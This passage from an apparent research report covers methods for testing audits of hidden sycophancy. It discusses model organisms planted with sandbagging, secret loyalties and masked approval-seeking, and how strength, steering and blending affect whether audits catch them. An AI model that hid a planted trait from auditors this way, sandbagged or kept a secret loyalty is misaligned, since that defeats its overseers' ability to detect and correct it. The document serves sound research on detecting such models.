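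Two of the three benign models had distracting habits. Baobab overused double negatives and repeated the options in multiple-choice questions, while Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic as it reasoned. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing. One of the sandbaggers, Oak, had the same habits as Baobab, so those habits alone could not reveal which models were benign.

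The auditing team could train the models only in its second phase, which added 80 person-hours. It did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the team assigned to each model.

| Model | Correct label | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
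| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified only one of the five models correctly in phase one and two in phase two. The hit rate stayed at 50%, but the team caught a different sandbagger in each phase. False alarms fell from all three clean models to two of them.

Distracting habits can't explain every false alarm, because Yew had none. The team had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted reference but still gave Yew the highest probability of sandbagging in phase one. The team ran out of time to train Yew in phase two, so the estimate never changed.

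Anthropic's audit produced no false alarms on two benign models, and the first phase of this game produced three false alarms on three benign models. Both samples are tiny, and the two rates don't estimate the same quantity, because the methods and traits differed and only the institute's team was trying to make benign models look suspicious. Nobody tries to make a production model look suspicious, so the three-in-three rate is probably too pessimistic for ordinary use. But a test that has been tried only on well-behaved controls may still raise false alarms on a production model with harmless peculiarities.

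### Differences that come from the test's wording

Even with good controls, the wording of a test can create differences unrelated to the planted trait. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found two such problems in SycEval, a benchmark that scripts a user's objection and records whether the model gives way. The SycEval paper had reported that models give way more often when the objection comes before their answer than when it comes after.

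However, the two versions differed in content as well as timing. At the two weaker of SycEval's four levels of objection, the early version named a particular answer, while the late version only told the model it was wrong. Gupta and colleagues added the missing case, a late objection that names an answer. They then measured the follow rate, the share of final answers that match the answer the user proposed. The effects below are in percentage points, and a negative timing effect means models followed early objections less often than late ones.

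| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer | Effect of objecting early, with an answer named both times |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free answers | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free answers | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer always raised the follow rate, by 14.1 to 49.5 points, with the largest rise in Llama's free answers to the weakest objection. Once both versions named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five cases. Llama's free answers provide the clearest evidence for this explanation, because the naming effect was large at the two weaker objection levels and almost disappeared at the two stronger ones, where SycEval's late objections already named an answer.

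Part of the naming effect is not sycophancy, because the user sometimes proposed the correct answer to a question that the model had got wrong. For Qwen2.5-3B, naming raised the follow rate from 12.1% to 77.8% on those questions, but only from 18.5% to 43.5% on questions that the model had answered correctly. The smaller rise is the one relevant to harmful sycophancy. *Not One Belief* (2026) also separates the effect of disagreement from the effect of naming an answer. It finds that challenges that don't name an answer make models abandon correct answers but don't lead them to fix wrong ones.

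The second problem was an instruction about answer format. Benchmarks often tell a model to reply with a single letter so that a program can grade it. Gupta and colleagues moved this instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On the same 36 questions, Qwen2.5-3B then gave in to the objection 19.0 points more often and Qwen3-4B 7.8 points less often. The drop for Qwen3-4B was not significant by itself, but the difference between the models was. The two instructions also differed slightly in wording. When they moved an identical sentence in a cleaner test with free answers, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 5.1 points less often, while Qwen3-4B hardly changed.

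Researchers need to use identical wording for organisms and clean models, but that may not be enough. Fine-tuning can change how a model responds to a format instruction, and researchers could mistake that change for sycophancy. They can check for this by running the test with the instruction in each position and seeing whether the gap between the organism and its control persists.

The kind of pushback a test uses could also affect which clean models it falsely flags. Huang and Zhang tested eleven frontier models on short moral scenarios in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026). In some trials the user asserted the opposite verdict, and in others the user only challenged the model's answer. Across the ten models in their main comparison, the two kinds of pushback produced almost unrelated rankings, with an average correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5-mini by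 38.1 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13.1, while a mild challenge moved them by 4.7 and 21.7 points respectively.

Emotional framing has a similar effect. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) tested nine open models on the same situations, each worded in eight ways. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often made the models more sycophantic, but a model's score under neutral wording did not predict how much the framing would change it. Two clean models with the same neutral score could therefore have different false-alarm rates in a test with many distressed users.

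Some models also change their answers without any pushback. Huang and Zhang measured this by replaying each conversation with the user's objection deleted and everything else unchanged. On some arithmetic problems, Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer 26% of the time. They also found that an opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger when a model's repeated answers to a scenario were divided than when they all agreed. If fine-tuning makes an organism less certain, the organism may give way more often without having been made more sycophantic.

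Subtracting the rate at which a model changes its answers without pushback removes part of this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organism changes 45% of its answers after an objection and its clean counterpart changes 25%, so the organism looks 20 points more sycophantic. If the organism changes 25% of its answers when the objection is deleted and the clean model changes only 5%, the objection has added 20 points for each. The whole difference comes from the organism's inconsistency, and a test that flagged it for that would also flag an equally inconsistent clean model.

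## Making organisms of graded strength

How often a test catches an organism depends partly on how sycophantic the organism is. A test may catch every model that flatters users 90% of the time but miss most that do so 30% of the time. To find where a test starts to fail, researchers need organisms that range from barely to blatantly sycophantic, and they need to know how sycophantic each one is.

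Researchers can't set the strength of the implanted sycophancy directly. They choose a nominal dose, such as 500 planted examples or 1,000 training steps, and then have to measure how sycophantic the resulting model is. Doubling the dose may double the strength, change nothing, or switch the behaviour on almost completely.

### Measuring strength

Researchers measure implant strength by subtracting the clean counterpart's behaviour rate from the organism's on the same eliciting prompts. An eliciting prompt, such as a user's confident but false claim, gives a model an opportunity to show the trait.

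Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organism gives in to a mistaken user on 120 of 200 prompts and its clean counterpart does so on 40 of 200. The strength is 60% − 20% = 40 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200), or about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 31 to 49 points. With intervals this wide, researchers could not confidently rank this organism above one measured at 35. Weak organisms need even more care. If the two rates were 30% and 20%, narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 570 prompts per model. Repeating a few prompts many times is a poor substitute for using more prompts, because the result then depends heavily on which prompts the researchers picked.

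Researchers also need to check for leakage, where the trait appears on prompts that should not elicit it. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses two matched sets of prompts that differ only in whether the trigger is present, and reports the behaviour rate on each.

Two models that show a behaviour at similar rates on eliciting prompts can show it at very different rates on other prompts. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained versions of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts that favoured one politician, but only when the user already held certain views. One 7-billion-parameter version was also trained on contrasting examples in which the model should refuse. It showed the behaviour in 69.5% of the intended conversations and 1.5% of similar ones without the triggering views. A version trained without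 the contrasting examples showed it in 77.0% and 22.0%. The intervals for 69.5% and 77.0% overlap, but an auditor who raised the right topic without the triggering views would see the second model misbehave about fifteen times as often as the first.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) show that researchers can control both quantities. They planted three harmless traits, including a preference for Italian food, using several training recipes, and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until organisms with the same trait showed it about equally often. Nearly all ended up within six points of a reference organism. Leakage averaged 0.14% and never exceeded 1.0%. They made the adjustments on one set of prompts and reported the results on another. Separate prompts matter because a researcher who picks the best-looking organisms from noisy measurements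 will tend to pick some that looked right only by chance.

### Planted examples, training steps and contexts

The most obvious way to weaken an implant is to dilute the planted data with ordinary conversations. Lamerton and Roger cut the planted share of the training mix from 12.5% to 3.125% by adding more ordinary data, so the model still saw planted data about 48,000 times. They then tested each model on 200 conversations.

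| Planted share of the mix | Behaviour rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 54.6% to 68.0% |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 57.7% to 70.8% |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 48.6% to 62.2% |

Labelling these models "strong", "medium" and "weak" by their planted share would put them in the wrong order. The results suggest that the share of planted data matters much less than one might expect when the number of exposures stays the same. Dilution may still have an effect, since the fall of six points from the first model to the last has an interval of roughly −4 to 16. Weakening the implant would probably require fewer exposures, which this experiment did not try. The figures are behaviour rates rather than strengths, because nobody has subtracted a clean model's rate on the same conversations.

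Stopping training early reduces exposures, but the behaviour may not grow gradually. Lamerton and Roger planted a much simpler behaviour, in which a fixed phrase from the user made the model declare its love for the politician. The rate of this behaviour rose sharply between 640 and 832 training examples and reached 100% by 896. At eight examples per update, the steep part lasted only 24 updates, so a researcher who saved the model every few hundred updates would have found no intermediate strengths.

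Leakage, the model's tendency to produce the declaration without the phrase, instead peaked at 21% at around 1,024 examples and fell to 1% by 16,000. An organism saved early could therefore be easier to catch than one saved late, even though both respond to the phrase every time. Sycophancy is a broader behaviour than reciting a sentence and may well grow more smoothly. The full loyalty, which was also broader, took about 60,000 training conversations to reach 70%.

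Researchers can also vary the share of contexts that trigger the trait. They might train one organism to flatter users on every subject and another to flatter them only about their business plans. This changes how often an auditor will see the behaviour, but not necessarily how strong it is when it appears. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one organism flatters in 5% of its answers on any subject, and another always flatters, but only on a subject that makes up 5% of conversations. Their overall rates are the same, but on that subject the first flatters in 5% of its answers and the second in all of them. An auditor who tried 20 random prompts would have a 36% chance of never reaching the second organism's subject, while an auditor who knew the subject could expose the flattery with one or two prompts.

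A single strength figure can't describe both kinds of variation, so researchers should report the behaviour rate within the triggering contexts and, separately, how common those contexts are in the test. Kane and colleagues trained a sycophantic model to endorse flawed reasoning only when nobody would review its answers. That model could score high on the first measure and close to zero on the second.

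### Steering along an internal direction

Steering needs no further training. Researchers push the model towards the trait by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, and they can make the push as large or small as they like.

Yang and colleagues found such a vector by taking 450 questions with two possible answers, one of which agreed with the user. They recorded the model's activations at each answer, subtracted one set from the other and averaged the differences. To steer the model, they changed the activations at one layer as follows:

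new activation = old activation + α · σ · v

Here v is the averaged difference scaled to length one, σ is the typical spread of activations along v, and α is the nominal dose. The researchers gave three models 20 prompts that sought agreement or praise, and an AI judge graded the sycophancy of each answer from 0 to 100. These are the average grades with steering at layer 15.

| Dose (α) | SmolLM3-3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
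|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 27.2 | 21.5 |
| +1 | 32.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| +2 | 40.0 | 30.5 | 38.0 |
| +3 | 49.5 | 34.5 | 48.5 |

The same dose affected the models differently. SmolLM3 became steadily more sycophantic, Tülu hardly changed until the second step, and OLMo gained only about seven points in all. The answers remained coherent, and random vectors of the same size had no clear effect, so the direction itself seems to matter. The figures are rough because they come from only 20 prompts, and the standard error on SmolLM3's 26.5-point rise is 6.7 points. The figures are also average grades rather than shares of sycophantic answers, so researchers would need to count sycophantic answers before reporting an implant strength.

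Judged only on two-option questions, SmolLM3 would have seemed less sycophantic at the strongest dose. Its average probability of choosing the sycophantic option fell from 83% without steering to 65% at +3. Yang and colleagues traced the drop to a side effect of the vector, which also pushed the model towards option A. That option was "Agree" in 200 of the 300 questions, and the vector pushed the model towards it even when the user would have preferred the model to disagree.

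Steered models have another drawback as organisms. A test that reads activations may detect only the added vector, particularly if its designers found their own sycophancy direction in a similar way. Detection would then rise with the dose, but this would not show that the test could find sycophancy learned in training.

### Seven levels of rewritten answers

Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, graded answers rather than models. They wanted to find internal features that rise steadily with sycophancy and use them to steer a model away from it. They asked Llama 3.1 8B for a neutral answer to each prompt, then had it rewrite that answer three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. A separate AI judge scored all seven versions from −10 (extreme rejection of the user's view) to +10 (extreme sycophancy).

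| Level | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | −9.22 | −10 |
| −2 | −8.52 | −9 |
| −1 | −5.78 | −8 |
| 0 (neutral) | 6.04 | 8 |
| +1 | 9.70 | 10 |
| +2 | 9.88 | 10 |
| +3 | 9.50 | 10 |

The rank correlation between level and score was 0.887, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering, but a rank correlation ignores the size of the steps. A single rewrite lowered the score of the neutral answers by almost 12 points, whereas three rewrites in the other direction never raised it by more than four. The top three levels scored practically the same, with level +3 slightly below level +2. Fine-tuning one organism on the answers from each of those levels would probably produce three organisms of about the same strength.

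Answers given under instructions to be neutral scored 6.04 on average, already well towards the sycophantic end of the scale. An organism measured against that baseline could gain at most about four points, however blatant its flattery. If moderate and strong organisms both reach the top of the scale, they will look equally strong. Researchers can leave more room by choosing prompts on which the clean model is rarely sycophantic, or by using a judge whose scale still separates mild flattery from extreme flattery.

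### Blending with the base model

Blending starts with one strong organism and mixes its weights with those of the model it came from:

W = (1 − q)·W_base + q·W_planted

W_base is the original model's weights and W_planted is the organism's. Setting q = 0 gives the base model, q = 1 gives the full organism, and q = 0.5 puts every weight halfway between its values in the two models.

This is especially easy when researchers have planted the trait with a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. LoRA training leaves W_base unchanged and learns two small matrices, A and B. The organism's weights are then W_base + s·B·A, where s is a fixed scale. Putting this into the blending formula gives:

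W = (1 − q)·W_base + q·(W_base + s·B·A) = W_base + q·s·B·A

The two portions of the base model add up to one whole copy, so the blend is the base model plus the adapter multiplied by q. In practice, researchers multiply one setting, usually called lora_alpha, by q. Wang and colleagues used a lora_alpha of 32 in their organisms, so a half-strength blend has a lora_alpha of 16. Halving both A and B instead would be a mistake, because their product would shrink to a quarter.

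The adapter shrinks in proportion to q, but the behaviour usually doesn't. Wang and colleagues trained medical organisms to let a patient's age, race or sex sway their answers. One organism favoured aggressive treatment for young patients in 72% of test questions, compared with about 30% for the base model. If this effect had shrunk in proportion to q, the rate at q = 0.8 would have been about 64%. But the first two blends, down to q = 0.8, had rates of 74% and 76%, and the rate didn't fall below the researchers' 60% minimum until q = 0.6. The test set had just 50 questions, too few for the apparent rise to be meaningful, but the rates for the race and sex organisms also barely fell between q = 1 and q = 0.6.

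This may be because the full organism is much more likely to give the biased answer than any other, so shrinking the adapter by a fifth narrows the gap, usually without changing which answer the model gives. Researchers who want a weak organism should therefore space their blends closely in the region where the rate falls, rather than assume that q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 will give evenly spaced strengths.

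Wang and colleagues used blending to repair organisms rather than to grade their strength. As q fell in the age-bias series, the organism's medical accuracy rose from 82% to 97% of the base model's, and its reasoning became harder to tell apart from the base model's. This makes the blends more realistic but harder to use as a graded series. A weaker blend has less of the planted trait and also less damage from training, so either change could explain why a test catches it less often. Researchers could separate the two by blending a neutral fine-tune with the base model at the same values of q. If the test's false alarms on the neutral series fall as q falls, the damage is causing at least some of them.

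Blending is probably the best of these methods to start with when making a graded series of sycophants. It takes one training run, allows very fine steps and leaves the trait in the weights, where a test would have to find it in a real model. But blends of one organism share its training data and accidental quirks, so ten blends are not a sample of ten independent organisms.

### What the AuditBench screen measured

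Kane and colleagues' screen of 13 AuditBench organisms is a good example of checking measured strength before running a test. It has two preregistered requirements. The implanted behaviour must appear at a rate of at least 50% on trigger prompts, which excludes implants that rarely appear. The lower end of the 95% interval for the organism's lead over the ordinary model must also be at least 20 points, which excludes behaviour that the ordinary model shows nearly as often.

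The requirement on the interval is stricter than requiring a measured lead of 20 points, especially when there are few prompts. If the ordinary model had a rate of 30% (an invented figure), an organism tested on 100 prompts would need a measured lead of about 34 points to pass. With 400 prompts, it would need about 27 points.

The six failures included Defer-To-Users, Flattery, Self-promotion and a secret loyalty to Russia. The only organism close to sycophancy that passed was Contextual Optimism, which praises the work of Anthropic's researchers. For this organism, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in the user's employer. In one pair, the user describes a badly flawed safety evaluation and says they work at Anthropic in one prompt and at OpenAI in the other. A difference between the two answers would be hard to explain without the planted trigger.

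Flattery may have failed the screen as much because of the measurement as because of the implant. Sheshadri and colleagues designed these models to praise users in ways that seem appropriate. The judge in the screen looked for unwarranted praise of weak work instead of honest criticism, and its instructions reserved the top score for answers with no real criticism. A model that praised an essay warmly and then listed its faults could be behaving exactly as trained and still score low. Researchers should therefore measure strength with a definition that matches the planted behaviour, and use a second measure if the test is meant to detect something narrower.

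A pass mark suits an experiment that needs clear positives, as this one did. In a graded series, it would exclude the weak organisms, which are of greatest interest because a test is most likely to start failing on them. For such a series, it makes more sense to keep every organism and report its strength with an interval.

### When the behaviour is hidden

None of these measurements works on a masked organism. Its measured strength is close to zero whether the motive has survived intact or disappeared.

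An organism's behaviour is an uncertain guide to its motive, even before masking. *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of publicly available organisms and found only limited evidence in most of them that an internalised belief, rather than a conditioned response, was driving the behaviour. One organism might flatter 80% of the time out of habit, and another 30% of the time because it has an approval motive. The second would be a stronger example of what the test is meant to detect, even though it flatters less often.

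Researchers need something else to stand in for the strength of a masked motive. The simplest candidate is the organism's strength before masking. Using it takes no extra work but assumes that masking leaves the same proportion of the motive in every organism. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) casts doubt on this assumption by citing a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most behaviours planted in organisms, and that simple behaviours compatible with the model's instructions survive best. Training aimed directly at sycophancy could erase even more.

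If an organism has a secret trigger, its makers can get more direct evidence by measuring, after masking, how often the behaviour occurs with the trigger present. The invented figures below, in points above a clean model, show how the two measures can give conflicting results.

| Masked organism | Strength before masking | Visible strength after masking | Strength after masking, with the trigger |
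|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 1 | 50 |
| B | 60 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 25 |

If strength is measured before masking, a test that missed B would have missed one of the two strongest organisms. But the trigger suggests that masking removed most of the trait from B, so B may belong with the supposedly cured organisms rather than the positives. C was half as strong as B before masking but now seems to retain far more of the trait.

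A third possibility is to measure how easily the behaviour comes back. Researchers could train each masked organism on a few examples of sycophancy and count the steps until it gives in to users half the time, then do the same with a clean model that has had the same anti-sycophancy training. If the organism needs fewer steps than the clean model, more of the trait presumably remains, and a larger difference would suggest a stronger trait. Kane and colleagues found that their organisms relearned planted behaviours faster than controls, but for most behaviours the gap was largest when they trained only 3% to 10% of the parameters. Every organism would therefore need the same training settings.

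Their comparison was also between organisms and controls, not between weaker and stronger organisms, so it remains unknown whether relearning speed tracks strength. Researchers could find out by first measuring relearning speed in unmasked blends whose strengths they have already measured. If the test being evaluated also relied on retraining, they would need a different measure of strength, because otherwise they would be checking the test against its own method. A habit might also return as quickly as a motive, so fast relearning would show that something had survived masking, but not that it was a desire for approval.

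## Detection rate as a function of implant strength

A test's hit rate depends on the implant strengths of the organisms it is tried on, because strong organisms are usually easier to catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a test flags 14% of organisms with an implant strength of 3.3 points and 89% of those at 30 points. A laboratory that tries the test on five of the weak organisms and fifteen of the strong ones can expect a hit rate of about 70%, while a laboratory that tries the same test on fifteen weak and five strong can expect about 33%. Neither figure predicts how often the test would flag a model at 10 points.

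Engineers who inspect metal parts for cracks had the same problem. The US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on measuring how well inspections work, describes their early attempts. At first they divided the number of cracks found by the number inspected, which gave one detection rate for cracks of every size. Then they grouped the cracks by size, but narrow groups held too few cracks for a reliable rate, and wide groups mixed easy cracks with hard ones. Eventually they assumed that the detection rate varies smoothly with crack size and fitted one curve to all the cracks. Researchers can do the same for organisms, with implant strength in place of crack size.

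### The detection curve

A common form of the curve is:

P(flag | d) = g + (1 − g − l) / (1 + (d50/d)^b)

The left-hand side is the probability that the test flags a model of implant strength d. Four quantities set the shape of the curve.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| g | False-alarm rate, at zero strength | 0.05 |
| l | Share of organisms the test misses however strong they are | 0.02 |
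| d50 | Midpoint, where the curve is halfway between g and 1 − l | 10 points |
| b | Steepness around the midpoint | 2 |

With these invented values, the curve gives the following flag rates.

| Implant strength (points) | Flag rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 3.3 | 14% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 30 | 89% |
| 100 | 97% |

The detection rate at the midpoint is 52% rather than 50% because it lies halfway between 5% and 98%. The 14% rate at 3.3 points overstates the test's ability to detect implants, since the test would flag 5% of models with no implant.

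The detection limit is the strength at which the test reaches a chosen hit rate p. Rearranging the formula gives:

detection limit = d50 × ((p − g) / (1 − l − p))^(1/b)

For a 90% hit rate, the limit is 10 × (0.85 / 0.08)^(1/2), or about 33 points. It is very sensitive to l, the miss rate for the strongest organisms. If l were 8% instead of 2%, the limit would double to 65 points. If l were more than 10%, there would be no 90% limit, because the curve would level off below 90%. With l at 2%, changing the steepness b to 4 lowers the limit to 18 points, and changing it to 1 raises the limit to 106, which no organism can reach because strength can't exceed 100 points.

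### Two tests with the same average

Suppose researchers compare the test above with a second one that has the same false-alarm rate, l and midpoint, but a steepness of 1. They try both tests on equal numbers of organisms at three strengths.

| Implant strength (points) | First test (b = 2) | Second test (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 14% | 28% |
| 10 | 52% | 52% |
| 30 | 89% | 75% |
| Average | 51% | 51% |

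The two tests have the same average detection rate, but their detection curves cross at an implant strength of 10 points. The second test detects twice as many of the weak model organisms as the first, while the first detects more of the strong ones.

Engineers would usually prefer the first test. The Department of Defense handbook states that the purpose of a trial is to find the largest crack an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. *A Statistical Framework for Improved Automatic Flaw Detection in Nondestructive Evaluation Images* (2017) applies the same rule by comparing three methods on the upper part of their curves. The rule makes sense for cracks because small ones are often harmless and a later inspection can catch them once they grow. It is less clearly right for an approval motive, which could rarely show in tests and still matter in a model with millions of users.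 Developers should decide which strengths worry them before choosing between tests.

### Two older uses of the curve

Perception researchers call this kind of curve a psychometric function. It relates the intensity of a stimulus, such as the contrast of a faint pattern, to how often a person detects it. Treutwein and Strasburger's *Fitting the psychometric function* traces the fitting of such curves back at least to Gustav Fechner in 1860. The paper describes the function with the same four quantities and mentions that toxicology and materials research face the same statistical problem.

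In perception research, l usually represents lapses, such as a blink at the wrong moment. A lapse is an accident, so a second trial will probably succeed. When the subject is a language model, l also counts misses that recur on every run because the test leaves out the topic that triggers the sycophancy. For example, a test with no questions about business will always miss an organism that flatters users only about their business plans.

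Materials engineers call the curve a probability-of-detection curve. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (2026) applies it to an AI system that looks for cracks, and names the Department of Defense handbook as the most prominent standard. A newer industry standard, *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023), covers inspections that give only yes-or-no results.

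*Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) defines two flaw sizes that engineers use to summarise the curve. The first, a90, is the size at which the estimated probability of detection is 90%. The second, a90/95, is the upper 95% confidence bound on a90. People often describe a90/95 as the size that an inspection finds 90% of the time with 95% confidence.

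The upper bound is the safer figure to quote for a sycophancy test. If the estimated limit were 33 points and its upper bound 50 (invented figures), the evidence would support a claim of 90% detection only at 50 points and above. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) reports that the two percentages were originally arbitrary, although engineers still treat them as best practice. A developer could reasonably choose different ones, provided it did so before seeing the results.

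### Fitting by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the values of g, l, d50 and b that make the observed verdicts most probable. For each model, a candidate curve gives the probability P that the test flags it. A model that was flagged contributes a factor of P, and one that passed contributes 1 − P. Software adjusts the four values until the product of these factors is as large as possible.

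Suppose a test passes a clean model and flags two organisms with implant strengths of 10 and 30 points. Under the example curve, the probability of these three verdicts is 0.95 × 0.515 × 0.887, or 0.43. If the midpoint were 20 points instead of 10, the probability would be 0.95 × 0.236 × 0.694, or 0.16. The verdicts are therefore almost three times as probable under the first curve. A real fit needs far more than three models, but the calculation is the same.

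Setting l to zero, which assumes that a good test never misses a very strong organism, can badly distort the fitted slope. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* gives an example in which an observer had one trial left out of six blocks of 50. That trial was at the highest intensity, where the observer had made no errors. When the observer missed it, the fitted slope fell from 1.05 to 0.56 with l fixed at zero. With l free to vary, the slope hardly changed and the estimate of l became 1.4%.

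A single miss has this effect because it is almost impossible under a steep curve with l = 0. With b = 4 and the other example values unchanged, the chance of missing an organism at 90 points would be about 1 in 7,000, so the fit can account for the miss only by making the whole curve shallower. With l = 0.02, the chance rises to 1 in 50, so the curve can stay steep.

Letting l vary helps only if there are enough strong organisms to estimate it. According to the guidance for the Palamedes Toolbox, a program for fitting psychometric functions, trials below the upper plateau contain almost no information about l. Prins tried to replicate Wichmann and Hill's claim that letting l vary removes nearly all the bias, but found systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes. A miss at the highest strength tested may also mean only that the curve has not levelled off yet.

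Another option is to limit the values that g and l can take. Wichmann and Hill kept l between 0 and 6%, and *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, a study of eyesight, kept g below 5% and l below 1%. Vision researchers have long experience of how often attentive people make such errors, but nobody has comparable experience with tests for hidden motives, and the sandbagging game showed that the false alarm rate can be far above 5%. Researchers who impose limits should report them and repeat the fit with looser ones.

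### Why the fit needs clean models

Clean models have no implant to detect, so d is zero and their flag rate equals g. Without clean models, researchers can't tell whether a 14% flag rate on weak organisms reflects a 5% false-alarm rate plus some real detection, or a 14% false-alarm rate and no detection.

A wrong value of g also distorts the rest of the curve. If researchers assume that g is zero, they treat every accidental flag on a weak organism as a real detection, which makes the fitted curve shallower. The Department of Defense handbook describes a case in which inspectors had found all 12 of the flaws larger than about 0.15 inches, yet their fitted a90 values were more than an inch. Many hits on small flaws had lowered the fitted curve for large ones. When noise causes such hits, the handbook recommends a curve with a minimum above zero, and g sets that minimum.

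It also recommends at least three times as many unflawed inspection sites as flawed ones. Engineers can meet this with few pieces of metal, because one piece may contain many independent sites, whereas testing a clean model yields only one verdict.

### Using scores instead of verdicts

Many tests compute a score before giving a verdict, and fitting the scores gives more precise results than fitting the verdicts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clean models score 20 on average, each point of implant strength adds 0.5 to the score, and individual models scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 5. The test flags any model that scores 30 or more. The hit rate is 50% at the strength where the average score reaches the threshold, which is (30 − 20) / 0.5 = 20 points. A 90% hit rate requires a strength of about 33 points, where the average score is 1.28 standard deviations above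 the threshold. The test would also flag about 2% of clean models by chance.

This approach gets more information from each organism because it distinguishes a score of 29 from a score of 5, even though both are passes. It also shows how the curve would move if the threshold changed. But it assumes that scores rise linearly with strength and vary by the same amount at every strength. The Department of Defense handbook warns that software will still draw a curve when such assumptions fail, and the curve will be wrong. Researchers should plot the scores before fitting anything.

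### Where to place the strengths

Organisms that the test always catches or always misses add little information about the part of the curve in between. The most useful organisms have implant strengths in the range where the flag rate is rising. In a study of X-ray weld inspection, Xia and colleagues first used a simulator to find roughly the size at which cracks became too faint to see, then centred their sample of cracks on that size. Researchers could do something similar by testing a few blends of one organism with its base model before training the full set.

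The spacing of implant strengths also matters. Engineers in the 1980s spaced flaw sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale, but the Department of Defense handbook now recommends even spacing on a linear scale, which estimates a90 more precisely. For six organisms between 5 and 55 points, logarithmic spacing gives strengths of about 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and 55, while linear spacing gives 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55. If the 90% limit is near 33 points, the linear set has more organisms around it. Estimating l still requires a few very strong organisms.

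The handbook also reports that trials tend to include too many large flaws, because small ones are difficult to make and often come out larger than planned. Researchers who train model organisms may have the same difficulty making weak implants.

### Errors in the measured strength

The formula treats d as exact, but researchers estimate it from a limited number of prompts. Random error in d makes the fitted curve too shallow. For a straight-line fit, the standard result is:

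fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Measurement error in implant strength reduces the fitted slope of detection rate against strength to V / (V + E) of the true slope, where V is the variance of the model organisms' true strengths and E is the variance of the measurement error. With 200 prompts per model, the measurement error typically has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If the true strengths have a standard deviation of 10 points, the fitted slope is then 100 / (100 + 20), or 83%, of the true one. If they have a standard deviation of only 5 points, it is 55%. The formula is only approximate for a curve, but measurement error still makes the fitted curve flatter than the true one.

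This is in tension with the advice to place organisms near the detection limit, because bunching them together reduces V. Measuring strength with more prompts solves this and takes far fewer resources than training more organisms.

A curve that is too shallow understates the test's detection rate on models with strong implants and overstates it on models with weak ones. Overstating it is more dangerous, because that would encourage a developer to trust a negative result on a weakly sycophantic model.

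Measurement error matters more for weak organisms because the formula depends on the ratio d50/d. An error of four points hardly matters when the true strength is 60 points, but when it is 5 points, the error could make the organism look nearly twice as strong or almost clean. Some weak organisms will have a measured strength below zero, where the formula has no meaning. Researchers shouldn't drop these organisms or relabel them as clean. A better fit treats each organism's true strength as unknown and uses the measured value and its standard error as evidence about it.

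### Below the weakest organism

A fitted curve extends down to zero, so it gives a hit rate even for strengths that nobody has tested. That rate depends heavily on the formula used for the curve. Suppose that researchers have clean models and organisms at 10 and 30 points, but none between 0 and 10. The Weibull function, a different S-shaped curve that perception researchers often use, can match the example curve exactly at 0, 10 and 30 points. At 3.3 points, it gives a flag rate of 22%, while the example curve gives 14%. After subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate, the Weibull curve implies almost twice as much real detection as the example curve, and the researchers couldn't tell from their data which curve is right.

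*Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2005) found in simulations that fitting a curve of the wrong form gives wrong values for every parameter except the threshold. The middle of a detection curve is therefore much more reliable than its ends. Even near the data, the choice of formula affects the result somewhat. In one example in the Department of Defense handbook, a90/95 was 0.197 inches when the fit used crack size and 0.211 inches when it used the logarithm of crack size. The handbook warns against trying several formulas and reporting the one with the smallest limit.

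If the weakest organism has a strength of 10 points, researchers should report hit rates from 10 points upwards and the false-alarm rate at zero, and leave the range between zero and 10 blank. That range may well contain the models that matter most, so researchers may need to train weaker organisms to fill it.

### When detection does not rise steadily

Organisms with stronger implants are sometimes harder to detect. The formula can't represent this, because the detection rate it predicts always rises with implant strength. A drop in the observed rate may only be chance. For example, if a test flags 8 of 10 organisms at 20 points and 6 of 10 at 40, chance could easily produce the difference.

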